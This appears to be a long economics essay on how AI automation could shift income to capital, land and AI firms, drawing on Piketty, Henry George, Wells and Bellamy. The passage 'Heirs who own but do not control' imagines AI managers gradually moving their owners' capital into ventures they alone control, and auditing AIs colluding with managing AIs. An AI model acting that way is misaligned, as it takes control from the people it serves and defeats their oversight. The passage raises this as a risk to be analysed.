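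Companies may slow automation without anyone planning it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change, more than the abilities of AI, will set the pace of its effects. If wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, slow adoption would change the outcome as well as delay it, because it gives owners time to build up the capital that keeps labour scarce. The same technology could raise wages if it spread over fifty years and sharply reduce them if it spread over five. But AI may itself make adoption faster. Offices once had to redesign their routines around each new computer system, whereas an AI agent may be able to learn the existing routines, and new companies have no old routines to change.

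### A higher share or the whole of it

Accumulation may also stop by itself. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replied to Trammell and Patel that capital's share can rise without reaching 100 percent. Savers keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. An elasticity above 1 slows the fall in returns but does not guarantee that they stay high enough. If they fall too low, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 60 or 70 percent of income.

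AI could raise the threshold as well. Chips lose value because they wear out and because next year's chips are better. Albrecht considers it plausible that the most advanced AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year. If savers also want a 3 percent return for waiting, this hardware has to earn 33 percent a year for anyone to keep investing in it.

Suppose the elasticity is 2, and capital is worth three years of output and receives a third of income, so it earns about 11 percent a year before depreciation. If better technology lets the same machines and workers produce more, the long-run result depends on the return that savers require.

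| Productivity | Required return | Capital per worker | Capital share | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 11% | 16 times as much | 67% | 4 times as high |
| Doubles | 33% | A third as much | 22% | 1.7 times as high |
| Quadruples | 11% | Grows for ever | Approaches 100% | Grows for ever |
| Quadruples | 33% | 2.6 times as much | 44% | 4.8 times as high |

Capital grows forever only if productivity more than triples when the required return is 11 percent, or rises more than ninefold when it is 33 percent. So Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone does not reduce labour's share to zero. In the second row, capital loses value so fast that capital's share of income falls.

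The 33 percent figure is too high for the economy as a whole, however, because buildings, power lines and railways last for decades and will make up much of the capital even in a heavily automated economy. Obsolescence, unlike wear, also doesn't reduce what a chip can do. A chip that loses 30 percent of its price when a better one comes out still does as many calculations as before, and the owner's next purchase buys more computing power for the same money. Investors need a high return to make up for the falling price, but the amount of useful capital can keep growing. Korinek and Suh assume in their simulations that capital wears out at 10 percent a year and earns 50 percent a year under full automation, though nobody knows whether robots would really earn that much. Raising depreciation to 30 percent would cut long-run growth from 18 to 8 percent a year, but labour's share would still go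 to zero.

Albrecht describes a second way labour's share could fall to zero, in which people and machines are perfect substitutes and labour becomes worthless. Restrepo's model shows that labour would keep some value, because a person who can do exactly what a machine does can still earn what it costs to rent the machine. Labour's share then shrinks because the number of machines grows, so this outcome also depends on capital accumulation.

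Whether capital ends up with 70 or 99 percent of income may matter little to a worker with no savings. In the table, wages grow without limit in the outcome with the highest capital share. The greatest danger to workers is fast automation of the remaining tasks, which Albrecht's threshold does not rule out. Capital's share matters more for the gap between owners and everyone else, which widens further if the richest owners also save more or earn better returns.

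### Labour's share so far

Fortune (2026) reports that labour's share of American income fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the government began counting in 1947, while profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of output. Production grew by 1.7 percent, while hours worked grew by only 0.3 percent. Pay rose by 2.6 percent, roughly the same as inflation.

AI is probably not the main cause of the fall in labour's share. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the gap largely predate the AI boom, and that labour's share could fall below 50 percent if the gains keep going to capital and a limited number of firms. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) treats the weak pay of recent years as part of a decline that began in the 1980s. *Capital versus Labor Share of Income*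 (Jayakumar, 2026) quotes research by Loukas Karabarbounis showing that labour's share had already reached its lowest level since the Great Depression by 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until November of that year.

The size of the decline in labour's share depends on which parts of the economy one counts. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share has reached 44 percent in American business outside farming, but is lower and has risen less in the economy as a whole. The business figures leave out government, which employs many people and makes no profit.

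Economists have attributed the fall in labour's share of income to cheaper machines and computers, companies moving production abroad, and unions losing members, among other things. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that much of it came from sales shifting to very large companies that spend relatively little on labour, rather than from the typical company paying its workers a smaller share. Rognlie's point about housing also applies here, and firms may also be charging higher markups. Income from housing and markups goes to owners, but neither requires machines to have become better at replacing people.

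Other countries show a weaker trend. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that workers' share of world income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points in twenty years, to 52.3 percent. Karabarbounis and Neiman found declines in 42 of the 59 countries with enough data up to 2012. But in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (2020), Gutiérrez and Piton pointed out that many countries count housing and the self-employed as part of the corporate sector, which the United States mostly does not. After correcting for this, they found that labour's share had fallen in the United States but had stayed fairly stable in most other advanced economies. German and French companies could buy the same computers and robots as American companies, so if technology alone had caused the American decline, labour's share should have fallen by a similar amount in Germany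 and France.

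## Fortunes that compound across generations

When capital earns most of a country's income, people's incomes depend mainly on how much capital they own. A salary ends when the earner dies, but a fortune can keep growing under heirs or trustees. Wells's *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899) follows one such fortune for two centuries.

### The sleeper who owned half the world

Wells's hero, Graham, falls into a trance in the 1890s and wakes 203 years later as the legal owner of more than half the world. He had only a moderate property when he fell asleep, but a childless cousin who had grown rich from a new kind of road then left him everything in trust. An American who had lost both sons left him even more. Twelve trustees invested the money, bought newspapers and political parties, and hid the fortune's growth behind other names. By the time Graham wakes, they govern in his name.

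Compound interest alone would not have given Graham half the world's wealth. At 5 percent a year, a fortune becomes about 20,000 times as large in 203 years. But an economy that grows at 3 percent becomes about 400 times as large over the same period, so the fortune's share of the economy rises only about fiftyfold. Graham would have had to start with 1 percent of the world's wealth to end up with half. Starting from a millionth, he would have had to sleep for almost 700 years. Wells made up the difference with the two bequests and the trustees' political power.

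The fortune's owner, Graham, also spent almost nothing and had no children. If the trustees had paid out about 2 percent of the fortune each year, it would have grown only as fast as the economy, and Graham's share of the world would never have risen.

### Why large fortunes grow faster

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) made this comparison famous as *r* > *g*, where *r* is the return on capital and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. If *r* is 5 percent and *g* is 3 percent, the owner of a fortune can spend 40 percent of the income from it and the fortune will still grow as fast as the economy. If the owner spends less, it will grow faster.

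Piketty argued that the rich pull ahead because they save more of their income and earn higher returns. According to Trammell and Patel, his evidence on returns includes American university endowments, the largest of which earned the highest returns from 1980 to 2010. A large fund can hire better managers and choose from more investments.

The table shows how much these two advantages matter for three families that start with £100,000 each and live entirely on their capital.

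| Family | Return | Share of return saved | Growth of wealth | Wealth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% | £7.4 million |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5% | £1.1 million |
| C | 6% | 50% | 3% | £440,000 |

Family A ends up about 17 times as rich as family C. Most of the gap comes from saving, since A has 6.5 times as much as B even though both earned the same return. Family C is still more than four times as rich as it was at the start.

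### Wealth before and after 1914

In *Top Wealth Shares in the UK over More than a Century*, Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli (2018) used records of estates left at death to calculate that the richest 1 percent in Britain owned roughly 70 percent of all personal wealth before the First World War. That share then fell for more than sixty years, to below 20 percent by about 1980, and has risen somewhat since. Piketty found a similar fall in France, from about 60 percent in 1910 to about 20 percent in 1970.

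Piketty attributed the fall mainly to the two world wars and the policies that followed them. Inflation wiped out the value of government bonds, investors lost much of what they owned abroad, and governments taxed the rich heavily to pay for the wars. Britain's top rate of estate duty was 8 percent in 1894, 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. If a family pays the duty once every thirty years, a 40 percent rate slows the growth of its fortune by about 1.7 percentage points a year, and an 80 percent rate by more than 5. The 40 percent rate would have removed most of the two-point lead that Graham's fortune had over the economy, and the 80 percent rate all of it, though many families avoided the duty by giving their property away before they died.

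Daniel Waldenström's *Richer and More Equal* (2024) puts more weight on the wealth ordinary people built up in homes and pensions, which reduced the top share of wealth even where large fortunes survived. In 1918 fewer than a quarter of households in England and Wales owned their homes, and by the early 1970s about half did.

The British figures do not support a strong version of Piketty's claim, because the top share, though extremely high, was roughly level between 1895 and 1914. Heirs seem to have been spending, dividing and losing fortunes about as fast as others were building them up. The share's later fall depended on high taxes and on wages that let people save for a house.

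### When nobody can save out of wages

Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty is wrong about the past because of the self-correction they illustrated with hammers. Without it, they say, capital's share of income would have stayed roughly constant for so long only by coincidence. Wages also allowed each generation to acquire capital. Young workers bought it with their savings, lived on it in old age, and so left the next generation better equipped and better paid.

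Under full automation, people without capital would have little or no wage income to save, unless something else kept wages high. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to belong eventually to the biggest savers among those who are richest at the transition and their heirs. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment for workers who had too little of it. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

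Piketty's comparison of *r* and *g* also means something different in an economy where capital earns all the income, because growth there comes from reinvesting that income. If capital earns 20 percent a year and owners reinvest half of it on average, the economy grows by 10 percent. The return exceeds the growth rate whenever people consume anything, so *r* > *g* no longer shows that some fortunes are growing faster than others. To gain a larger share of the economy, an owner has to save a larger fraction of income than other owners or earn a higher return. Someone who reinvests 90 percent gains 18 percent a year, and after 50 years owns a share more than 30 times as large as at the start.

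If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had the same luck, inequality would stop growing. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might then settle at about 0.95, the level it would have if 5 percent of people shared all the income equally and the rest had none. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise above 0.95 because saving rates and returns will differ.

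One reason for unequal returns is that many of the fastest-growing companies sell shares only to founders, employees and large investors. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 percent now. Much of a modern company's value is in technology that outsiders find hard to judge, and publishing the details would help its competitors. Large investors can afford to look into such a company privately, so they will pay more for its shares than the public. AI could reverse this trend by making such companies easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply. But if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to go public to raise money from everyone else.

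Inheritance would also matter more. Without wages, a child's eventual wealth would depend on how rich the parents were, how many children they had, and how much they passed on. If an heir squandered a fortune, neither the heir nor any descendants could earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect families to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. Charitable foundations might grow as well, and may outlast the private fortunes that funded them. American law generally requires them to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, but at a return of 20 percent they could do that and still grow by 15 percent.

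### Who owns the capital now

If the owners at the time of the transition keep their lead, today's distribution of wealth matters a great deal. The richest 1 percent of American households now own 32.5 percent of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, and the poorest half own 2.3 percent, according to Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. The average household in the top 1 percent is about 700 times as rich as the average household in the bottom half. The top 1 percent's share was 22.5 percent in 1990, according to Kiowa County Press's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*. Piketty estimates that it was nearly half in 1928 and 1929, but he used different methods, so the comparison is rough.

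Wealth is also concentrated within the top 1 percent. In early 2026 the richest tenth of that group owned $25.1 trillion, almost half of the group's total (Federal Reserve, *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that this tenth has more than doubled its wealth since 2019, while the wealth of the other nine-tenths has grown by 68 percent.

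Rising share prices are the main reason for the recent increase, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). CBS News attributes much of last year's market rise to investment in AI. The bottom half gained little from it because they own only 1.1 percent of company shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Much of what they own is housing, and Trammell and Patel doubt that a cheap house will gain much from automation, because it produces nothing that an automated economy needs.

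A fall in share prices would reverse some of this. Shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The figures also compare groups rather than follow families, so they cannot show whether old fortunes are compounding or new ones are replacing them.

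Ownership of the private AI companies is narrower still. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. New investors have since diluted these stakes. Microsoft's shareholders indirectly owned part of OpenAI, but if the poorer half of American households held 1.1 percent of Microsoft, in line with their share of the stock market, they owned only about 0.3 percent of OpenAI through it.

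### Models of concentration

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, modelled how automation could concentrate wealth even if all households followed the same saving rule and earned the same return. Each year a random fraction *p* of households lose all their wealth and start again with only their wages. The loss stands for whatever might end a fortune, such as a spendthrift heir or a failed investment. The surviving fortunes have to grow fast enough to replace the wealth that disappears, and people will save that much only if the return is high enough:

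*r* = *ρ* + *pσα*

Here *ρ* measures how impatient people are to consume, *σ* measures how reluctant they are to put off consumption, *p* is the share of households that lose everything each year, and *α* is capital's share of income after depreciation. The surviving fortunes grow at the rate *pα*. If *p* is 5 percent and capital receives 20 percent of income, they grow by 1 percent a year. If capital receives 90 percent, they grow by 4.5 percent a year, and the few that survive for a long time become huge.

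In the basic version of the model, among people with equal wages, the richest 1 percent receive a share of income equal to 0.01 raised to the power 1 − *α*.

| Capital's share of income | Share of income going to the richest 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 95% |

The first row is far below the actual American figure, so the table shows the direction of the effect and is not a forecast. Moll and colleagues get realistic results from a fuller version of the model that includes risky investments. In that version, automating routine jobs since 1980 accounts for about 75 percent of the increase in inequality among top American incomes. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes automation caused the whole fall in labour's share of income. But the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even as interest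 rates on safe government bonds have fallen.

Caselli and Manning's argument that new technology raises the average wage depends on a constant interest rate, so a higher return also weakens that argument. In one example from Moll and colleagues, automation raises output by 11 percent and the return on wealth from 6.5 to 7.2 percent, but lowers the average wage by 1 percent.

Lasting differences in investment returns drive the results in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. Some households earn several percentage points more than others, and a household that beats the average one year can expect to keep about 92 percent of that lead the next. Without new taxes, the richest 1 percent come to own about 24 percent of wealth. This may be too low, because the simulation replaces each household that dies with one that has little wealth, so nobody inherits a large fortune. The simulation also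 covers a country that pays licence fees to foreign owners of AI. Those owners reinvest their income, and foreigners eventually own about 70 percent of the country's capital.

Ownership can also affect how much an economy produces. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, compared two scenarios. In the first, few households own the profits from automation, low-skilled workers lose much of their paid work, and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete. Consumption and the capital stock end up lower than without automation. In the second, ownership is broader and productivity grows faster, and consumption and the capital stock end up higher than without automation. The scenarios differ in several ways besides ownership, so they do not isolate its effect. A rough comparison with recent data puts the United States near the boundary between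 them.

### What ends a fortune

Large families divide fortunes among more heirs, but fast growth can outpace the division. At 9 percent a year, wealth grows about thirteenfold in thirty years, so each of three heirs would still receive more than four times what the parents started with. At 3 percent, each would receive about a fifth less than the parents started with. Heirs who marry other heirs also recombine some of the divided wealth.

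Taxes can do more, as Britain's estate duties suggest, but the rate needed to keep a fortune's share of the economy from rising depends on how much faster the fortune grows than the economy. If a fortune grows at 9 percent a year and the economy at 3 percent, even an 80 percent tax every thirty years would leave the fortune's share slightly higher than it was thirty years earlier.

Bad investments have ruined many rich families. AI advice might prevent the worst mistakes, but owners would still have to choose how much risk to take. Suppose an investment either doubles or halves each year, with equal chances. Its average gain is 25 percent a year, yet someone who puts in everything is back where they started after one good year and one bad one. Someone who always puts in half their wealth gains 50 percent in the good year and loses 25 percent in the bad one, which compounds to about 6 percent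 a year. This follows the *Kelly rule*, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who roughly follow this rule end up owning almost everything. Heirs who invested more cautiously would therefore fall behind, even if they kept their money.

So far, new founders have probably been the strongest check on old family fortunes. The Spokesman-Review (2026) reports that Elon Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when his rocket and AI company SpaceX began trading on the stock market. He made most of that fortune in one lifetime. Trammell and Patel think new founders will stop overtaking old fortunes once AI can found companies, because whoever owns the AI will receive the founder's share. Until then, the arrival of AI could change who is richest more than usual, so the richest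 people at the transition may not be the richest people today.

### Heirs who own but do not control

Graham's trustees controlled the half of the world that he owned. Human heirs could be in the same position if AI systems managed their capital. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay cited in a reader's reply to Trammell and Patel, argues that AIs would come to own most capital and that the human share would fall to almost nothing. Fast technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and investors cannot buy a little of everything because the most promising ventures are new and hard for outsiders to value. AIs would have better information about which ones to buy, so people would be left with the older and less valuable kinds.

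British landowners' share of national income similarly fell in the nineteenth century as industrial profits rose. But they kept their land, and many stayed rich for generations, so a falling share does not have to mean losing everything. The argument is also incomplete without a reason why human owners would not hire AIs to find the new investments for them.

The law does not currently let an AI own property, but a manager can gain control of property without owning it. Suppose that each year an AI moved 1 percent of the capital its owner still controlled into ventures that the AI alone controlled, and both parts earned the same return. The owner would control about 60 percent of the total after 50 years, and 13 percent after Graham's 203 years.

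Owners could use other AIs to check the first one. Shareholders already depend on managers who know more than they do, and they still receive most of the profits because auditors, courts and rival companies limit how much managers can take. Those limits would fail if the auditing AIs cooperated with the managing ones, or if AIs also ran the courts. Whether heirs keep their fortunes would then depend less on how much they save than on whether the AIs do what their owners intend. Graham's trustees did not do what he intended, and when he woke up they tried to drug him so that he could not interfere.

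## Land and natural resources when machines do all the work

The owner of machines can compound a fortune by buying more of them, but the total supply of land is fixed. The American journalist Henry George thought this fixed supply determined who would get rich from invention. In *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, a chapter of his *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he argued that labour-saving machinery raises rent and leaves wages and interest unchanged.

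### From 20 to 18

George took his theory of rent from Ricardo. Farmers use the best land first and move on to worse land as they need more. The worst land in use earns no rent, because it yields only enough to pay for the labour and capital used on it. The owner of a better field collects as rent whatever it yields above that.

In George's example, the worst land in use yields 20, and the population cannot grow. An invention then cuts by a tenth the labour and capital needed for any output. Every farm dismisses some of its workers, who have to take jobs on any terms. Land that yields 18 was too poor to farm before the invention, but it now needs a tenth fewer workers, so a farmer can pay each of them the old wage. People always want more goods, so someone farms it.

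| Field's yield | Labour and capital, before | Rent, before | Labour and capital, after | Rent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 18 | not farmed | none | 18 | 0 |

If 18 fields were in use at the start, the invention frees enough workers to farm two more, which together produce 36. Rents on the 18 old fields rise by 2 each, also a total of 36, so landowners take the whole increase in output.

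George admitted that the margin need not stop at 18. If there were plenty of land yielding 19, the margin would stop there, and workers and capitalists would get part of the gain. If there were too little land between 20 and 18, the margin would fall below 18 and leave them worse off than before.

The result also depends on what the invention saves. If it made every field yield a ninth more with the same workers, no farm would dismiss anyone, the same fields would stay in use, and wages, interest and rent would all rise by a ninth. George nevertheless applied his conclusion to every kind of improvement, including sewing machines, telegraphs and honest city government.

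In *Henry George's Social Fallacies* (1883), the American economist Francis Walker replied that output can grow without using more land. A mill hand could spend half an hour or two hours on a pound of cotton, and the longer work made finer cloth without taking anything more from the soil. Wages had also risen. A British labourer had to work five days to buy a bushel of wheat in 1770, and two and a half in 1870. Cheap transport had meanwhile brought American grain to England and cut English rents.

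Walker was wrong to claim that better transport can only lower rents, since the railways that hurt English landlords enriched the owners of American prairie. But George had no good answer on wages. And according to Crafts's figures, British landlords lost part of their share of income to capitalists between 1770 and 1860.

### When production needs no labour

George also considered what would happen if inventions became so good that production needed no labour. Even the poorest land would then yield something without work. Wages and interest would fall to zero, and "rent would take everything". Anyone without land would live at the landowners' mercy, either as a pauper or "for the amusement of the land owners". George accepted that this might never happen, but he thought the world was moving towards it. He wrote that one could already ride for miles through the machine-worked wheat fields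 of California and Dakota without seeing a house.

Trammell and Patel describe much the same economy as George but conclude that the gains would go to the owners of machines. The disagreement starts with George's definition of capital, which according to Econlib was stored-up labour. A plough embodies the work of miners and smiths, so if labour costs nothing, a plough costs nothing either, and nobody will pay to hire one. George also thought that experience supported him. In *The Effects of Machinery* (1883), he noted that interest rates had tended to fall during a century of invention, and he attributed most of the great gains of capitalists to monopoly.

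Trammell and Patel's machines need no labour, but building more of them means giving up other goods. Robots that spend a year building more robots cannot make anything else that year, so their owner expects a return for waiting. While there is enough room and material for more robots, that return can stay high however many robots there are, and land earns little because it is not scarce.

Trammell and Patel agree with George about the final outcome. They expect the share of income going to natural resources to rise to 100 percent if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but they think it may stay low for a long time before that.

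Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also expect the gains to go to machine owners. In their model, income flows to whichever indispensable input grows most slowly. Software is easy to copy, so that input is the hardware it runs on, and the share of income going to computers and robots approaches 100 percent. But the model omits land and energy. If production could not do without them, then by the same reasoning income would eventually flow to their owners.

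### How easily machines can replace land

The outcome depends on how easily other inputs can replace natural resources, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity is low if every new factory needs its own plot, power supply and ore, and high if builders can add floors, recycle metals and use lower-grade ore.

Suppose natural resources earn 5 percent of income at the start, robots can do all the work people do, and the number of workers, human and robot, then grows a thousandfold on the same land. To keep the example simple, robots are the only capital.

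| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income going to resource owners | 98% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Total output | 20 times as high | 710 times | 910 times |
| Resource owners' income | 390 times as high | 710 times | 30 times |
| Combined income of robot owners and workers | −61% | 710 times as high | 950 times |
| Pay per worker, human or robot | −99.96% | −29% | −5% |

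The first column comes close to George's limiting case. Even there, the combined income of robot owners and workers rises to about five times its starting level by the time there are 19 times as many workers, before it begins to fall. Savers might also stop building robots long before the thousandfold increase. If they stop once each robot earns half of what it used to, the number of workers grows only about ninefold, and resource owners end up with a third of all income. All income would go to rent only if robots cost almost nothing to build and land were very hard to replace.

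Landowners actually earn most in the middle column, where their share doesn't change at all, because the economy grows so much more.

Pay falls in all three columns because each worker has less and less land to work with. In the earlier formula without land, extra capital never lowered the wage. When resources are fixed, therefore, owners can gain in a way that makes everyone else poorer in absolute terms, though the loss is small unless land is hard to replace. A worker whose pay buys as many manufactured goods as before can also be worse off if richer people bid up the price of housing.

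### What natural resources earn now

Trammell and Patel put the natural-resource share of world income at about 5 percent. They cite Eden and Kuruc (2024), *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, which adds up the income from minerals, fossil fuels, timber, cropland and pasture. The total is below 5 percent, and recently about 3 percent, with no trend since 1970. In farming societies, land alone has earned more than 20 percent of income. At today's share, poor countries could not catch up with rich ones by selling resources even if they owned all the world's natural resources, and foreigners own many of the resources within their borders.

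The world's population has doubled since 1970, and the amount of capital has grown even faster. Use of farmland, timber, fresh water and wild fish has grown much less. If people and machines were poor substitutes for natural resources, the share of income going to resources should have risen. It did not, so Eden and Kuruc conclude that the elasticity of substitution is close to 1, as in the middle column.

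This is good evidence about the past fifty years but much weaker evidence about full automation. Inventions that save land and fuel could have kept the share flat even if the elasticity was low, and in that case it would stay flat only if such inventions continued. The past changes were also small compared with those robots might bring. If resources became half as plentiful relative to everything else, the share would rise from 3 to 30 percent only if the elasticity were about 0.2, which is far from the estimate. If machines and workers increased a thousandfold, the same formula gives that rise at an elasticity of 0.72. Eden and Kuruc say they have little confidence in applying their result to populations much larger than today's.

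Landowners also keep more of what they receive than machine owners do, because land does not wear out. Rognlie (2016) argues that income after depreciation matters more for inequality than income before it, because it reflects what people can ultimately consume. If an automated economy spent 40 percent of its output on replacing old chips and robots, landowners with 5 percent of output would have more than 8 percent of what was left.

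None of these figures include urban land, and including it would make the share much higher. The Office for National Statistics estimated that land made up about half of Britain's net worth in 2016, most of it under buildings. Eden and Kuruc leave urban land out because people can make more of it by building on fields, and because its value comes mainly from the people and buildings nearby. George would have counted it, and he wrote that New York's elevated railways had made millions of dollars for their managers and hundreds of millions for the owners of the land they served, while the tenements stayed as crowded as before.

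AI might not raise city rents in the same way. An elevated railway makes the land near its stations more valuable, but an AI model works as well in Montana as in Manhattan, so no landlord can charge for being close to it. A lawyer pays New York rents partly because she earns more there, and that reason disappears if AI does the legal work. Trammell and Patel expect being near other people to add less to land values, though the very rich might still bid up the most beautiful beaches, and land under business parks could gain value.

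Data centres compete for scarce sites mostly because they need electricity. American companies are building them in the Gulf states because of the oil. PJM, which runs the largest American electricity market, pays power station owners to promise that their plants will be available. That payment rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, then hit a price cap of $329 for 2026–27, as PJM expected much more demand from data centres. A plot that already has a large grid connection can therefore sell for far more than neighbouring land without one.

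Most of this scarcity is temporary, like the scarcity of chips, because companies can build more power stations and cables. Raw land is still cheap. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres. A one-gigawatt data-centre campus that ran entirely on solar power might need about 30,000 acres of panels. At the Montana price, that land would cost less than $30 million, under a tenth of 1 percent of the $41 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for the campus. Land would have to become hundreds of times more expensive before its owners took much of the income from such a project.

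### Taxing land

George proposed taxing the value of land and, according to *Does Georgism Work?*, paying everyone a citizen's dividend. The idea has returned with AI. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a dividend for Americans funded by taxes on large companies and on the unimproved value of land, as Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* recounts.

A tax on machines gives people a reason to build fewer of them or to build them abroad, whereas a tax on land can't reduce the amount of land or move it abroad. Suppose the most any tenant would pay for a plot is £1,000 a year. If the government takes £800 of that, the landlord keeps £200 and still does better by letting the plot than by leaving it empty, so production carries on as before. The landlord can't pass the tax on to the tenant, who won't pay more than £1,000.

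The tax has to fall on the land alone, because if it also takes part of what a farmer earns from an irrigation system, fewer farmers will install one. Separating the two values is hard, since the land and the irrigation system usually sell together for a single price. Minerals are even harder to tax this way, because companies will not look for new deposits if the government takes everything they find.

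A land tax can never raise more than the land earns. In the same example, nobody would want to own the plot if the tax were £1,200. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of income today, so a tax on them could raise no more than that. Including urban land raises the limit, because a city's residents and businesses cannot easily all move away together. Trammell and Patel think the limit would fall back to about 5 percent if capital could move anywhere without cost.

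In George's limiting case, rent would be all of income, so the tax could pay for everything. In the economy Trammell and Patel expect, the tax would leave machine owners with nearly all they had, but it could still prevent poverty. If output per person grew twentyfold and resources still earned 5 percent of income, taxing all of that share would give everyone a dividend as large as today's average income.

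## Whether AI companies can keep the profits

A company can collect rent, much as a landlord does, if nobody else can make what it sells, or make it as cheaply. In the 1880s many Americans feared that companies would soon have this power over oil, railways and most of what people bought.

### Bellamy's last trust

A trust, in the business sense, began as a legal arrangement in which the owners of competing companies handed their shares to a single board of trustees. In his 1888 novel *Looking Backward From 2000 to 1887*, Edward Bellamy imagined the trusts merging until only one was left. His hero falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000, and a Dr Leete explains what happened. Syndicates took over every railway and every important product. Department stores absorbed the shops around them, and a hundred former shopkeepers worked as clerks under one roof. The remaining small businesses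 lived like "rats and mice", and small investors could find nothing to buy except shares in the big companies. Early in the twentieth century the survivors merged into "The Great Trust", which the nation owned.

The public had hated the trusts and failed to stop them, so Leete concludes that large companies must have had a real economic advantage. He admits that the new wealth went mainly to the rich, but says that going back to small firms would have meant general poverty. His argument holds only if costs keep falling however large a company gets, because otherwise the merging could stop at two or ten companies.

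Bellamy was right that there would be more mergers. Between 1895 and 1904 more than 1,800 American manufacturing firms disappeared into larger ones. But the giants did not go on to absorb each other. Standard Oil refined about 90 percent of American oil around 1880. Rivals grew up on new oilfields, and Standard Oil's share had fallen to about two-thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies. US Steel started in 1901 with about two-thirds of the country's steel production. It won its antitrust case in 1920, but its share still fell below half during the 1920s.

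### Why one company might win

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, examined whether the market for large AI models might end in monopoly. They began by noting that a company pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Adapting the model to a particular trade costs extra, and answering each question costs much less.

If a model costs £1 billion a year to develop and £20 a year per customer to run, a company with 100 million customers spends £30 a year on each of them, and one with 10 million spends £120. The larger company can charge £40 and make a profit of £1 billion a year. The smaller one can't survive against that price, because it would have to charge £120 to break even.

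Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Figures from the research firm Sacra imply that it spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in total, so most of the computing went on other things, such as developing new models. Serving customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of sales, which is still a lot compared with ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

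The number of companies that can survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models had been tripling every year. If customers together pay £12 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each company has to spend £1 billion a year on training, there is room for twelve companies. If training costs triple every year while the £12 billion doubles, there is room for eight companies after one year, five after two years and three after three years. If both triple, there is still room for twelve.

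Korinek and Vipra could not tell in 2024 whether the market for AI or the cost of compute would grow faster. For Anthropic, the market has grown faster. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026, while its spending on compute in the first nine months of 2026 was a little over four times that of the same period in 2025.

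The shortage of chips also favours companies that are already large. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that in early 2024 one company, Nvidia, had 98 percent of the market for the graphics processors used in data centres. Anthropic says that compute bought at short notice now costs it significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. A newcomer with no such contracts would have to pay the higher price for all its compute. Researchers also prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, so a newcomer may have to pay them more.

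The case for monopoly through user data is weaker. A company with more users can train on more examples of what people ask for and which answers they like. But Korinek and Vipra note that these examples are not the main source of better models, and the millionth conversation about fixing a spreadsheet adds less than the thousandth. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that if extra data loses its value fast enough, a company that is behind can gain more from new data than the leader. Unlike a social network, ChatGPT also does not become much more useful to one person when others join. Existing stores of data may matter more. Google has YouTube and Musk's xAI has posts from X, and by 2024 most American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software.

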